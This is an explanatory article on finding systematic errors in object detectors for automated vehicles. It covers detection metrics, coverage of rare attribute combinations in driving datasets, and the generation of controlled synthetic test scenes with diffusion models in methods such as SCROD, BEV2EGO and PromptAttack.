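# Testing object detectors with controlled synthetic driving scenes

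## Object detectors, average scores and systematic errors

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Automated vehicles use detectors to locate other road users in camera images, so a missed car can lead to a collision if no other sensor detects it. Developers usually judge a detector by its average score over thousands of photographs. That average can be high even if the detector almost always fails on one narrow kind of scene, such as a car of a certain colour at a certain angle in front of a certain background. Real test sets contain few or no photographs of most such scenes, so some researchers now generate the images they need.

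*Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023) introduced SCROD, a chain of image models that draws a single car with a chosen type, colour, angle, size and background. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) extended the method to several cars and named the result BEV2EGO.

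### Boxes, overlap and confidence

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely deployed family of detectors. As Terven and Cordova-Esparza explain in *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023), the first version produced five numbers for each box: two for the position of its centre, two for its width and height, and one for confidence. The network also scored every class in its training data. Many general-purpose detectors are trained on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes, including boats, suitcases and giraffes. A detector trained on COCO can therefore miss a car entirely, or place a box correctly around it but label it "boat".

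To decide whether a box is in the right place, testers compare it with the true box, which in a photograph is one that a person has drawn around the object. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = overlap / (true box + predicted box − overlap)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Suppose a car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, or 5,000 pixels, and the detector returns a box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This detection counts as correct if the threshold is 0.5, but at 0.75 it counts as a false alarm and the car counts as missed. The traditional threshold is 0.5, according to *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017), and COCO added stricter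 ones to reward detectors that place their boxes accurately.

Confidence is a score between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a calibrated detector as one whose scores match its actual rate of success, so boxes with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Detectors are often overconfident or underconfident on images unlike their training data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites evidence of miscalibration even on familiar data, and adds that a missed object has no confidence score. These problems matter for synthetic tests because a generated image is to some degree unfamiliar to any detector, and BEV2EGO's failure score, the Mean Median Score, is calculated from confidences. If the confidence for a car drops from 0.9 to 0.4 after a change of colour,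 the tester knows that colour affects the output, but not how much more often the detector will be wrong.

Most detectors that use convolutional networks, the older standard design, first produce several overlapping boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the extras. It drops every box below a minimum confidence, keeps the most confident remaining box, and deletes any other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit. It repeats the last two steps until every box has been kept or deleted. If the limit is 0.6 and two boxes with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 have an IoU of 0.8, NMS keeps only the box with confidence 0.9.

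Deleting overlapping boxes as duplicates works well for a car standing alone. When one car partly hides another, the two correct boxes may overlap so much that the program deletes one of them, and *Learning non-maximum suppression* treats occlusion as the hard case. Newer designs avoid this step. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, describe a version of YOLO that returns one box per object directly, as do detectors descended from the transformer model DETR. In detectors that still delete duplicates, a failure on a half-hidden car may come from the network or from the deletion step. Boreiko and colleagues score the two together, which seems right for a safety test, since the vehicle receives only the final boxes.

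### From matched boxes to mean average precision

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Lowering the minimum confidence usually raises recall but also produces more false alarms. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number. For a single class and a single IoU threshold, the evaluation program ranks all detections by confidence and matches them in that order to the real objects. In the COCO version, which *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) sets out, the program then takes 101 evenly spaced recall levels from 0 to 1 and records the best precision the detector achieves at each level or higher, with zero for levels it never reaches. Average precision is the mean of these 101 values.

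A detector is tested on four real cars and returns four boxes which are, from most to least confident, right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 for the first half of the cars, 0.75 for the next quarter and zero for the last quarter, because the detector never finds the fourth car. The average precision is 0.69. If the second box is the one from the earlier example that sits 20 pixels too far to the right, raising the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 turns it from a hit into a false alarm. The average precision then falls to 0.38, although the detector's output is the same.

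Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes and, on COCO, over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. It is usually given as a percentage. Jocher and colleagues report COCO scores between 40.9 and 57.5 for the five sizes of YOLO26, and a separate comparison, *YOLO26* (2026), lists a transformer-based detector, RF-DETR-XXL, at 59.9. Because the average includes thresholds so strict that slightly misplaced boxes count as errors, a score in the fifties does not mean that the detector misses nearly half of all cars. YOLOv5x6, one of the detectors in the BEV2EGO tests, has a mAP of 54.1 over all thresholds and 72.0 at an IoU of 0.5.

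A detector's mAP also depends on how people labelled the photographs. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel four common datasets. The number of labelled objects rose by 40% on COCO's validation images and by 60% on KITTI, a set of street scenes. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or tightly packed. The KITTI figure is inflated by regions that the original annotators had marked as "don't care"; among clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels high, missing labels amounted to only 2.4% of the original total. Detectors' scores changed under the new labels, but their ranking stayed largely the same. So mAP is more reliable for ranking detectors than for measuring how good each one is. In a generated scene, the tester knows where the cars are because the tester placed them, provided that the generator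 has drawn the scene as requested.

### A high average and a failing subgroup

Even with better labels, the average score would not show where the errors fall, a limitation that *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes for three standard driving datasets. Locating the errors requires a way to describe scenes. An attribute is a property of the scene that the tester sets, such as car type, colour, angle, size, position or background. *HiBug2* (2025), which describes a tool for debugging vision models, sorts attributes by whether they concern the main object, the background or the whole image. Images that share the same values for several attributes form a subgroup, which many researchers call a slice. *SafeFix* (2025) counts a slice as rare if it makes up less than a set fraction of the training data, for instance 5%.

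A hypothetical example shows how an average score can hide a detector's failure on a subgroup. A test set has 10,000 images with one car in each, and a detector finds 9,700 of the cars, or 97%. Forty of the images show an orange hatchback from behind on a wet road at dusk, and the detector misses the car in 38 of them. Its failure rate is 95% on this subgroup and 2.6% on the other images. If engineers fixed the fault completely, the overall detection rate would rise only from 97.0% to 97.4%, which could easily be mistaken for noise. A rival detector that finds 96.8% of the cars, including all forty hatchbacks, would rank below the original detector by average score.

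Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the usual formal criterion. Let ℓ be the error on one object and S the subgroup. Then S is an error slice if

average of ℓ within S − average of ℓ over all objects > τ

where τ is a margin that the tester chooses. In the invented case the difference is 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92, well above any sensible margin. Zhang and colleagues are wary of this criterion, since error rates in small groups fluctuate and a high one can arise by chance. With three photographs and three failures, nobody can say whether the colour of the car was to blame or a reflection that all three happened to share.

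Boreiko and colleagues define a systematic error as a set of attributes that uniquely characterises a scene, such that a particular detector performs consistently poorly on images of that scene. The detector must keep performing poorly as all the details the attributes leave open, such as the exact trees, clouds and shadows, change from image to image. Collections of photographs rarely allow this check because they seldom contain many images of the same scene with different details.

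An example from SCROD shows how narrow such an error can be. Boreiko and colleagues generated 16 images of a purple coupe on a foggy street in the morning, with the car at an angle of −80°. FCOS, a standard detector from the torchvision software library, labelled the car a suitcase in all 16, but labelled it a car in all 16 images at −70°. Two other detectors did better on the −80° images. RetinaNet was wrong in 25% of them and Faster R-CNN in none, so the pictures were evidently recognisable as cars. Because the 16 images share one drawing of the car and differ only in the surroundings, they are stronger evidence against an unusual background as the cause than against a flaw in the drawing to which FCOS was sensitive.

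Detectors also perform unevenly on real photographs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), an analysis of pedestrian detection, points out that detectors miss children more often than adults. A system trained mostly on people facing the camera might also struggle with people seen from the side. *HiBug2* separates errors caused by the data, such as rare cases, from those caused by the difficulty of the task, such as small or hidden objects. A distant car behind a van is hard for any detector, but a purple coupe turned by ten degrees should not be, so a failure on the coupe points more towards gaps in what the model has learned.

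Finding subgroups in existing photographs is slow. For their benchmark of 42 known error slices, Zhang and colleagues used about 12,000 images, and their annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices. The method also finds only subgroups that appear in the photographs, and many combinations of attributes never do. T-way coverage measures how many combinations appear.

### Making a test image to order

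A tester can obtain a particular scene in several ways. A simulator such as CARLA renders it from hand-made 3D models, which gives exact control but takes a lot of labour. Neural rendering turns recorded images of a real place into a 3D representation and shows it from new camera positions, but the images have faults where those positions are far from the recorded ones. A generative model creates a new image from a description, which scales easily to new subjects but gives looser control over geometry. Editing a real photograph, for instance by pasting one car partly over another, keeps real surfaces and light but limits the tester to the angles and colours in the photograph.

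SCROD and BEV2EGO rely mainly on diffusion models, a type of image generator. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models work. During training, a program mixes random noise into real images, and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in small steps, often hundreds of them.

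A text prompt, a short description such as "sedan is driving on snowy street", steers this process. A language encoder turns the words into numbers, and these enter the network at every step. Many systems strengthen the effect by predicting the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerating the difference:

noise to remove = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

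The larger the weight w, the more strongly the prompt shapes the picture.

The starting noise is set by a number called the seed, not by the prompt. With the same prompt, settings and seed, the generator should reproduce the same image. Changing only the seed gives a different image of the same specified scene, perhaps with other trees and another sky. Testing each scene with several seeds therefore provides the repetition that the definition of a systematic error requires. Boreiko and colleagues used 16 seeds per combination in SCROD and nine per scene in BEV2EGO.

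Diffusion models can also complete a partial picture. In inpainting, the user masks out a region and the model fills it to match the rest. In outpainting, the model generates the surroundings of a fixed object. A tester can therefore prepare a car with the right colour and angle, then have the model add a beach or a motorway around it, including shadows and reflections. Existing inpainting models do this badly, so SCROD and BEV2EGO both adapt one with further training, using techniques called LoRA and ControlNet.

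The scene has to be built in stages because text prompts specify geometry poorly. When Boreiko and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used diffusion model, for a blue sports car at the centre of a grey background, rotated by 50 degrees, it produced cars at varying and mostly wrong angles. Some cars ran past the edge of the picture, and in one case the model mixed up the colours of the car and the background.

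BEV2EGO replaces such descriptions with a bird's-eye-view (BEV) layout, a map of the scene from above that gives the road and each car's position and heading in numbers. In the published tests, the map shows a crossroads whose two roads are each 400 units long and 100 wide. The detector needs the ego view, which is the scene from the test vehicle's own camera. A car's position on the map can affect detection because it helps determine how large the car appears in the ego view and how much of it another car hides. Distant cars appear smaller, and two cars that are well apart on the map can overlap in the ego view if they lie in the same line of sight.

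## Why real test images miss rare combinations

Real test sets lack most combinations of attributes for three reasons. There are too many combinations to photograph, because each added attribute multiplies their number. Test vehicles record whatever happens along their routes, which is mostly ordinary, so unusual scenes hardly appear in the dataset. Attributes are also correlated, and some pairs of values almost never occur together even though they are possible.

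### How the number of combinations grows

For BEV2EGO, Boreiko and colleagues listed the values that each attribute could take, and their program drew every scene from this list. Multiplying the number of values for each attribute gives 219,450 combinations for a single car, not counting its position.

| Attribute | Number of values | Values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 19 | −90° to 90° in steps of 10° | 19 |
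| Car type | 5 | sedan, sports car, smart car, coupe, SUV | 95 |
| Colour | 11 | white, black, grey, yellow, red, blue, green, brown, pink, orange, purple | 1,045 |
| Background | 6 | forest, beach, city, snowy street, highway, lake | 6,270 |
| Image resolution | 7 | reduced by a factor of 1 to 4 in steps of 0.5 | 43,890 |
| Car size | 5 | 0.8 to 1.2 times the normal height | 219,450 |

The program could place the centre of a car at any of 10,501 points on the crossroads, which raises the number of combinations to about 2.3 billion. A second car's type and colour alone multiply that number by another 55.

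Many of these scenes look almost alike, since moving a car by one unit barely changes the picture. A tester could use a coarser grid, such as one with angles in steps of 20°, which reduces the 219,450 combinations to 115,500. But a coarser grid can miss failures that occur only in a narrow range of angles. FCOS labelled the purple coupe a suitcase at −80° and a car at −70°, and a grid that starts at −90° and uses 20° steps skips −80°.

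Even without positions, the grid is much too large for a photographic test set to cover. Ten thousand photographs with one car each could contain at most 4.6% of the 219,450 combinations, even if none repeated.

### What ordinary driving leaves out

On real roads, combinations do repeat, because some are far more common than others. Suppose that a combination occurs in a share p of all images. The chance that a random set of n images does not contain it is

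chance of absence = (1 − p)ⁿ

A random test set of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of missing a combination that occurs once in 100,000 images. A tester would need roughly 300,000 images for a 95% chance of getting at least one example. Real test sets are more likely to miss the combination than random sets of the same size, because many of their images come from the same videos and show the same cars moments apart.

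A single photograph is too little to estimate the detector's failure rate on that combination precisely. If the detector misses the car in it, the standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Sixteen misses in sixteen independent photographs would raise the lower limit to 79%, but collecting sixteen photographs of the combination would take about 1.6 million images on average.

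A detector can have many failures this rare, and together they can matter. If it fails on 1,000 different combinations that each occur once in 100,000 images, it fails on 1% of all images. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about 100 of these failures. Most would be the only example of their combination, so they would look like random error to the tester.

Measurements of a current driving dataset show how uneven its recordings are. In *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026) searched 850 recordings of real driving in American cities from the Argoverse 2 dataset. Each recording lasts 15 seconds, for a total of about three and a half hours. A program converted every video frame into a scene graph, which lists the objects in view and their relations, such as which car is in which lane. The researchers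 described traffic situations as ordered sequences of events and used software to find every match. A multimodal language model classified the weather and road surface from one image per recording.

| Condition | Following another car | Car cutting in from the right |
|---|---|---|
| All instances | 1,304 | 55 |
| Sunny | 872 | 34 |
| Cloudy | 422 | 20 |
| Rain or snow | 0 | 0 |
| Dry road | 1,190 | 48 |
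| Wet road | 114 | 7 |
| Snowy or icy road | 0 | 0 |
| Car ahead brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 65 | 3 |

The counts are approximate. Measured against a simpler rule-based search, the method found 78% of the cut-ins, and a few of its matches were wrong. The language model may also have missed some light rain. But errors of this size could not hide many cut-ins on snow. Ramdhan and colleagues chose Argoverse 2 because it emphasizes critical situations, so a collection of purely routine driving would probably contain even fewer. Some of the recordings show school buses, but none shows a bus stopping and extending its stop sign, so the team had to look for dashcam videos online and found seven usable ones.

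Combining two or three uncommon conditions soon leaves no examples to test. Only seven of the 55 cut-ins happened on wet roads. If hard braking were unrelated to the road surface, the expected number of wet-road cases among the three cut-ins with hard braking would be 0.38.

### Attributes that rarely occur together

In real driving footage, many attributes are correlated. A camera on a highway records cars mostly from behind, and a car is sideways across a lane only after a crash or spin, for example. A tester would want to know whether the detector finds that car. Another thousand hours of highway driving would add many rear views but perhaps no side views, so a larger dataset from the same routes does little to fill this kind of gap. In BEV2EGO's grid, a tester can request a side view on a highway as easily as any other combination.

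Correlation also makes failures harder to explain. If all the purple cars in a test set are on city streets and the detector misses them, the cause could be the colour or the street. To tell which, the tester needs purple cars elsewhere and cars of other colours on the same streets.

Developers usually split one collection of recordings into training and test images, so both sets have the same gaps. A combination that is rare or absent in the training images is likely to be rare or absent in the test images too, so the test is a poor measure of how the detector handles the combinations it was trained on least.

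### Measuring coverage

T-way coverage, a measure from software testing, puts a number on these gaps. A t-way combination consists of one value for each of t attributes, such as "purple" and "side view" for t = 2. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the coverage of a dataset D as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

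Here |Uᵗ| is the number of valid t-way combinations, and |Dᵗ| is the number of those that occur at least once in D. Only valid combinations count because some combinations are physically impossible, and a test set should not be penalized for lacking them.

An invented example has three attributes with two values each: colour (white or purple), view (rear or side) and background (city or snow). These give eight complete scenes and 12 pairs of values. The table compares two test sets of four images.

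| Image | Ordinary recording | Planned set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | white, rear, city | white, rear, city |
| 2 | white, side, city | white, side, snow |
| 3 | white, rear, snow | purple, rear, snow |
| 4 | purple, rear, city | purple, side, city |

Every value occurs in the ordinary recording, so its 1-way coverage is 100%. It contains 9 of the 12 possible pairs of values, so its 2-way coverage is 75%. The missing pairs are purple with side, purple with snow, and side with snow, which all combine two of the less common values. The planned set has the same number of images as the recording but contains all 12 pairs. Testers call such a set a covering array.

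Covering arrays can be small because each image covers many pairs of attribute values. Leaving out position, an image from BEV2EGO's grid has six attributes and so covers 15 of the grid's 1,096 pairs. A covering array for all the pairs needs at least 209 images, since each of the 19 angles must appear with each of the 11 colours. The minimum rises to 1,463 images for all combinations of three attributes and to 8,778 for four.

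The guarantee covers only combinations of up to t values. Neither set in the example contains a purple car from the side in snow, so both would miss a failure that needs all three values. The case for testing pairs comes from ordinary software, where studies have traced most faults to one input or to the interaction of a few. It is less clear that object detectors behave this way. FCOS's failure on the purple coupe may depend on the type, colour, angle and background together, and a test set that covers every pair could then easily miss it.

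Cody and colleagues tested whether combinations missing from the training data are harder for a model. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by various angles. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it had a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and its region in a map of the images learned by a second network. At 15°, the network correctly classified 96% of the images whose pairs of attribute values had all occurred in the upright images, and 81% of those with at least one new pair. At 45°, the figures were 49% and 18%.

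These results contradict earlier critics' claim that coverage is unrelated to error on natural inputs, at least for this small task. They also show that coverage is informative only if the tester picks attributes that affect the model. When Cody and colleagues left out the learned map, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because the loop and the ink density hardly change when a digit rotates.

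### Gaps in public datasets

In 2020, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch applied t-way coverage to driving images in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. They began with a simulated scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car. Ten attributes, including the time of day, the weather and the pedestrian's contrast with the background, gave 11,520 combinations. They assumed that a wet or icy street always reflects light, which removed 2,304 of them.

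Eight scenes that the team already had covered 175 of the 321 valid pairs, or 54.5%. A program for building covering arrays needed 15 more scenes to cover the rest, or 21 if it started from nothing. Over 100 trials, 21 randomly selected scenes missed about 28 pairs on average, 50 missed about three, and 100 usually covered them all. Gladisch and colleagues used the random scenes to represent untargeted driving. The comparison probably overstates how many pairs real recordings cover, since a random draw from a list picks icy roads about as often as dry ones.

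The team then measured two public collections of street images, Cityscapes and Audi's A2D2. Neither had detailed labels for attributes such as weather, so the researchers used the class labels that annotators had given to regions of each image. For every pair of classes, such as "bus" and "tunnel", a dataset could contain images with both, either one alone, or neither.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Possible pairs | 2-way coverage |
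|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

About 229 pairs are missing from the Cityscapes training images, and 195 of these are missing because three labels, including the one for the test vehicle itself, have the same value in every image. Much of the shortfall is therefore less serious than it looks. Some of the gaps in the validation images are real, however. None of those images shows a tunnel, so they cannot be used to measure how a model performs on any combination that includes one.

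High coverage on this measure also isn't enough to answer most of BEV2EGO's questions, because the measure only records which classes appear in an image. An image counts as containing a car if at least 50 of its pixels are labelled as car, so a purple coupe seen from the side and a white sedan seen from behind count the same. A dataset can therefore cover nearly every pair of classes and still lack almost every combination of angle, type and colour.

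In 2025, researchers at Bosch and the University of Kassel set out a way to connect such gaps with errors. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, write a model's overall risk as

R = Σ p(o) × R(o)

where o is a subgroup, such as red cars in forests, p(o) is how often it occurs, and R(o) is the model's average loss on it. A subgroup with a tiny p(o) barely affects the total, however large its own loss. Their analysis also separates a subgroup that is missing from one whose images are too similar. Fifty photographs of red cars in the same forest fill the category on paper but add little variety.

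Moustafa and colleagues distinguish a data gap, where there are too few images to judge the model, from a confirmed performance gap, where the model has clearly failed. They propose looking for both with combinatorial tests, raising t only for the combinations that matter most for safety, and then generating the missing images. They did not test this proposal experimentally. They also argue that rare subgroups tend to carry higher risk, and support this with a formula that divides by p(o). Dividing by p(o) only turns a total into an average within the subgroup, so it cannot show that errors are more frequent there. The rotated digits are better evidence for that claim.

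Generated data can also have gaps. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) compares 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2 with 2,050 scenes from the simulator CARLA. It represents each scene as a graph in which points are road users and lines show who is following, beside or opposite whom, then searches these graphs for 18 common traffic patterns.

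A car left the lane ahead at an intersection in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. Opposing traffic at an intersection appeared in 9.1% of real scenes and 2.6% of simulated ones. The simplest pattern, one car following another, was more common in the simulated scenes (42.3%) than in the real ones (31.8%). Mühlenstädt and Bause report that following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of real scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones, but overtaking is not among their 18 listed patterns, so it is hard to tell what they counted.

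The patterns matched only 62% of the points in the graphs, which suggests that much real traffic falls outside any short list that an expert writes. The graphs also leave out colour, lighting and everything else about how a car looks. Within those limits, the comparison suggests that synthetic data does not fill gaps automatically, since the simulated traffic was largely random yet less varied at intersections than real traffic. To fill a particular gap, the tester has to specify the missing combination.

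### Searching real photographs for weak slices

Real photographs are still worth examining first, because they contain no image-generator errors and any failure involves something a vehicle actually encountered. They also contain things that nobody thought to include in a list of attributes. The main obstacle to using them has been the labour of describing every image by hand.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) at the Lamarr Institute in Germany have automated much of this work in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They begin with attributes that safety experts have chosen. Large general-purpose models, known as foundation models, label each image with its values for these attributes. A search algorithm then looks for combinations of values on which the model under test performs badly. Every weak slice it finds already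 has a description that a safety engineer can use, whereas other methods group images by similarity first and leave people to work out what each group has in common. The team evaluated the method on four datasets, including Cityscapes and the driving collection BDD100K.

The automatic labels contain errors, which distort results most for rare slices. In the hypothetical test set with 40 orange hatchbacks among 10,000 cars, the detector misses 95% of the hatchbacks and 2.6% of the other cars. If the labelling is right 98% of the time, it correctly identifies 39 of the 40 hatchbacks but also mislabels about 199 other cars as orange hatchbacks. The failure rate in the labelled slice is then only 18%, so a tester might still notice the problem but would greatly underestimate it. Gannamaneni and colleagues' method includes a step to deal with such errors.

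No correction can help with a combination that nobody photographed. If 10,000 images were spread evenly over BEV2EGO's grid, only one in 22 combinations would have an image, and real images are far from evenly spread. The search therefore works best for broad slices such as "pedestrians at night" and runs out of examples as the description becomes more specific.

Developers can photograph some of the missing combinations themselves. Gladisch and colleagues suggest using the list of uncovered pairs to plan test drives, which is probably the best approach for a few important combinations. A team could hire a purple coupe and photograph it in snow, but it could not do this for thousands of combinations, and some scenes, such as a car sideways across a busy motorway, are too dangerous to stage in traffic. Generated images can supply these scenes, but without matching photographs, it is difficult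 to check whether a detector would fail in the same way on a real road.

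## Choosing which combinations to generate

A generator can produce a purple coupe in the snow as easily as a white sedan in a city, but every image takes computing time. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues needed about 14 seconds on one graphics card per usable image in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024). At that speed, generating nine images of each of the 219,450 combinations in BEV2EGO's grid would take more than ten months, even with every car in the same position. A tester can therefore generate only a small share of the possible scenes, and the rule for choosing them determines which failures the test can find.

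### Random sampling

Boreiko and colleagues chose BEV2EGO's scenes largely at random. They generated 1,200 scenes with two cars each and made nine images of every scene, or 10,800 images. Their program picked the first car's angle and position at random, with every allowed value equally likely. It then placed the second car 15 to 45 units from the first on each axis of the map, so the cars' centres were between 21 and 64 units apart. It set the second car's angle within 20° of the first car's, then sometimes turned the second car by a further 180°.

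These limits make occlusion more common, since two cars placed independently on a large crossroads would often be too far apart to overlap in the ego view. The resulting scenes also resemble real traffic, where neighbouring cars mostly travel in the same or opposite directions. But the test contains no pair of cars at right angles, so it cannot reveal a failure that occurs only when one car crosses behind another at a junction.

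The 1,200 scenes contain 2,400 cars. The table shows how thinly they spread as the description of a car becomes more specific.

| Attributes specified | Combinations | Average number of cars in each |
|---|---|---|
| Type and colour | 55 | 44 |
| Type, colour and background | 330 | 7 |
| Type, colour, background and angle | 6,270 | 0.4 |

About two-thirds of the 6,270 combinations in the last row never occur in the test, so a failure as narrow as FCOS's error on the purple coupe at −80° would probably go unnoticed.

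Forty-four cars are enough for a rough average. If a detector's failure score, from 0 to 100, typically varies by 30 points from car to car, the average over 44 cars has a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with about 11 for seven cars. Even if the detector handled all 55 pairs of type and colour equally well, the worst-looking pair would score about ten points above the average by chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the two cars in a scene share a background and face similar or opposite directions. The highest scores that Boreiko and colleagues list by type and colour are therefore best treated as candidates to retest with new scenes.

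A random set of this size almost certainly contains every pair of attribute values for a single car, but it probably lacks about a fifth of the 1,463 combinations of angle, colour and resolution. A planned set could include all of them with only 1,463 cars.

### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing uses planned sets of this kind, or covering arrays. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, joined it to image generation in a method called PromptAttack. The method tests image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture and draw no boxes. It works as follows:

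1. Experts list the attributes and their possible values.
2. A program selects combinations that together provide t-way coverage.
3. The program turns each combination into a prompt, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", and a diffusion model generates several images from it.
4. The classifier labels the images. Its error on an image is one minus the probability it assigns to the correct class.
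5. The program takes the median error over the images of each combination and ranks the combinations from worst to best.

The median reduces the effect of a few badly drawn images. The program can also rank combinations by the probability of a specific wrong label, such as "snowplow", without generating new images.

Metzen and colleagues first checked whether specific prompts are necessary. They generated 40,000 images from a prompt that mentioned only a car, and another 40,000 from prompts divided equally among 100 combinations of colour, background and type. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to identify the combination in each image. With the specific prompts, every combination made up at least 0.5% of the images, where an even split would be 1%. With the general prompt, at least one combination made up less than 0.01%. Without specific prompts, the generator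 therefore leaves gaps much like those in real test sets.

The team then tested whether PromptAttack could find planted errors. They built a classifier that used CLIP to choose between "car" and "truck", and added a rule that pushed cars of one particular colour, type and background towards "truck". They repeated this for 20 combinations. When PromptAttack generated at least 16 images per combination, it ranked the planted error at or near the top of the 100. Image quality had little effect, and five denoising steps were enough. The choice of generator had a large effect. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than two newer versions, which sometimes let the car's colour leak into the background.

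This check was easier than a real search because the planted errors used the same attributes as the prompts. The program also tested all 100 combinations, so the experiment did not show whether a smaller planned set would have included the right combination.

For a more realistic test, Metzen and colleagues tested five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to look for minivans that the classifiers mistook for other vehicles. Viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background gave 18,720 combinations. The researchers achieved 3-way coverage with 1,230 of them, or 6.6%, and generated 16 images for each.

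The prompt about the small orange minivan in the snowy forest produced one of the clearest errors. VGG16, an older classifier, labelled 25% of the images "snowplow". The newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%, which suggests that most of the images showed minivans. A third model, ViT-B/16, made the mistake in 300 of 1,000 images but was consistently right when only one attribute differed from a plain minivan scene. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often photographed in snowy forests, and that a rear view doesn't show that the plough is missing.

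The analysis found that the snowplow errors depended on at least three attributes together, so a set covering only pairs of values could easily have missed them. The prompt fixes five values, and even the 3-way set contained only about one in 15 of all five-value combinations.

The researchers also found 16 real photographs that matched the description. The classifiers labelled between six and eight of them "snowplow", so the weakness also affects real images. But ConvNeXt-B misclassified six of the real photographs and only 1% of the synthetic images. At least for that model, the failure rate on synthetic images was a poor guide to the rate on real ones, although 16 hand-filtered photographs are too few for a precise comparison.

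PromptAttack can also report errors that do not exist. If the generator fails to draw a minivan in most images of a combination, a classifier that correctly finds no minivan in them scores badly. Metzen and colleagues say testers cannot reliably catch this without a person or another source of correct labels. The prompt can also misdescribe other attributes of an image. Many snowplow images prompted as rear views were partly side views, and a prompt for minivans in front of people often produced no people. A tester who reads only the prompts could therefore blame the wrong attribute.

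An example from a simulator suggests that detectors have similar weaknesses to combinations of features. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) placed a car and a pedestrian in fixed positions and changed only the type of car, its colour and the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. The detector found both when the car and trousers were blue, but missed the car when they were white. With a different type of car and both colours still white, the detector found the car and missed the pedestrian, so no simple rule such as "the detector misses white cars" fits the results.

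### Adaptive search

Random and combinatorial selection choose scenes without using the detector's results. An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next scene. It works best with a graded score, because "found" or "missed" gives little guidance until the first failure. For example, if the detector's confidence for a car drops from 0.9 to 0.6 as the car turns, the search can turn it further, even though the detection is still correct.

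Tuncali and colleagues combined the two approaches in their simulator, using covering arrays for discrete attributes, such as vehicle type, and an adaptive search for continuous ones. To guide the search, they wrote each safety requirement as a formula whose value is positive if the vehicle meets the requirement and negative if it does not. For a rule against collisions, the value falls as the vehicles get closer. An optimizer adjusts the scene to make the value as low as possible. The same division would suit BEV2EGO's scenes, since a covering array cannot easily handle 10,501 possible positions.

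Le Coz and colleagues applied adaptive search to generated images. They tested a classifier that decides whether a picture shows a dog and is more than 99% accurate on ImageNet's validation images. They described scenes by weather, location, time of day, the dog's colour and viewpoint. After they removed impossible cases, such as snow inside a house, 1,032 combinations remained.

The search repeats three steps. A diffusion model generates images of one combination, the classifier labels them, and a selection program uses all the results so far to choose the next combination. CLIP first compares each image with all 1,032 prompts, and only images whose best match is the prompt used to generate them go to the classifier. Sometimes the team had to generate hundreds of images to obtain 50 that passed.

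The best selection method was a form of Bayesian optimization. It starts with ten random combinations and fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's accuracy from the attributes. It then tests the combination with the greatest potential to be worse than any found so far and updates the model with the result. Le Coz and colleagues compared it with a genetic algorithm, which mixes the attributes of the worst combinations and occasionally makes random changes.

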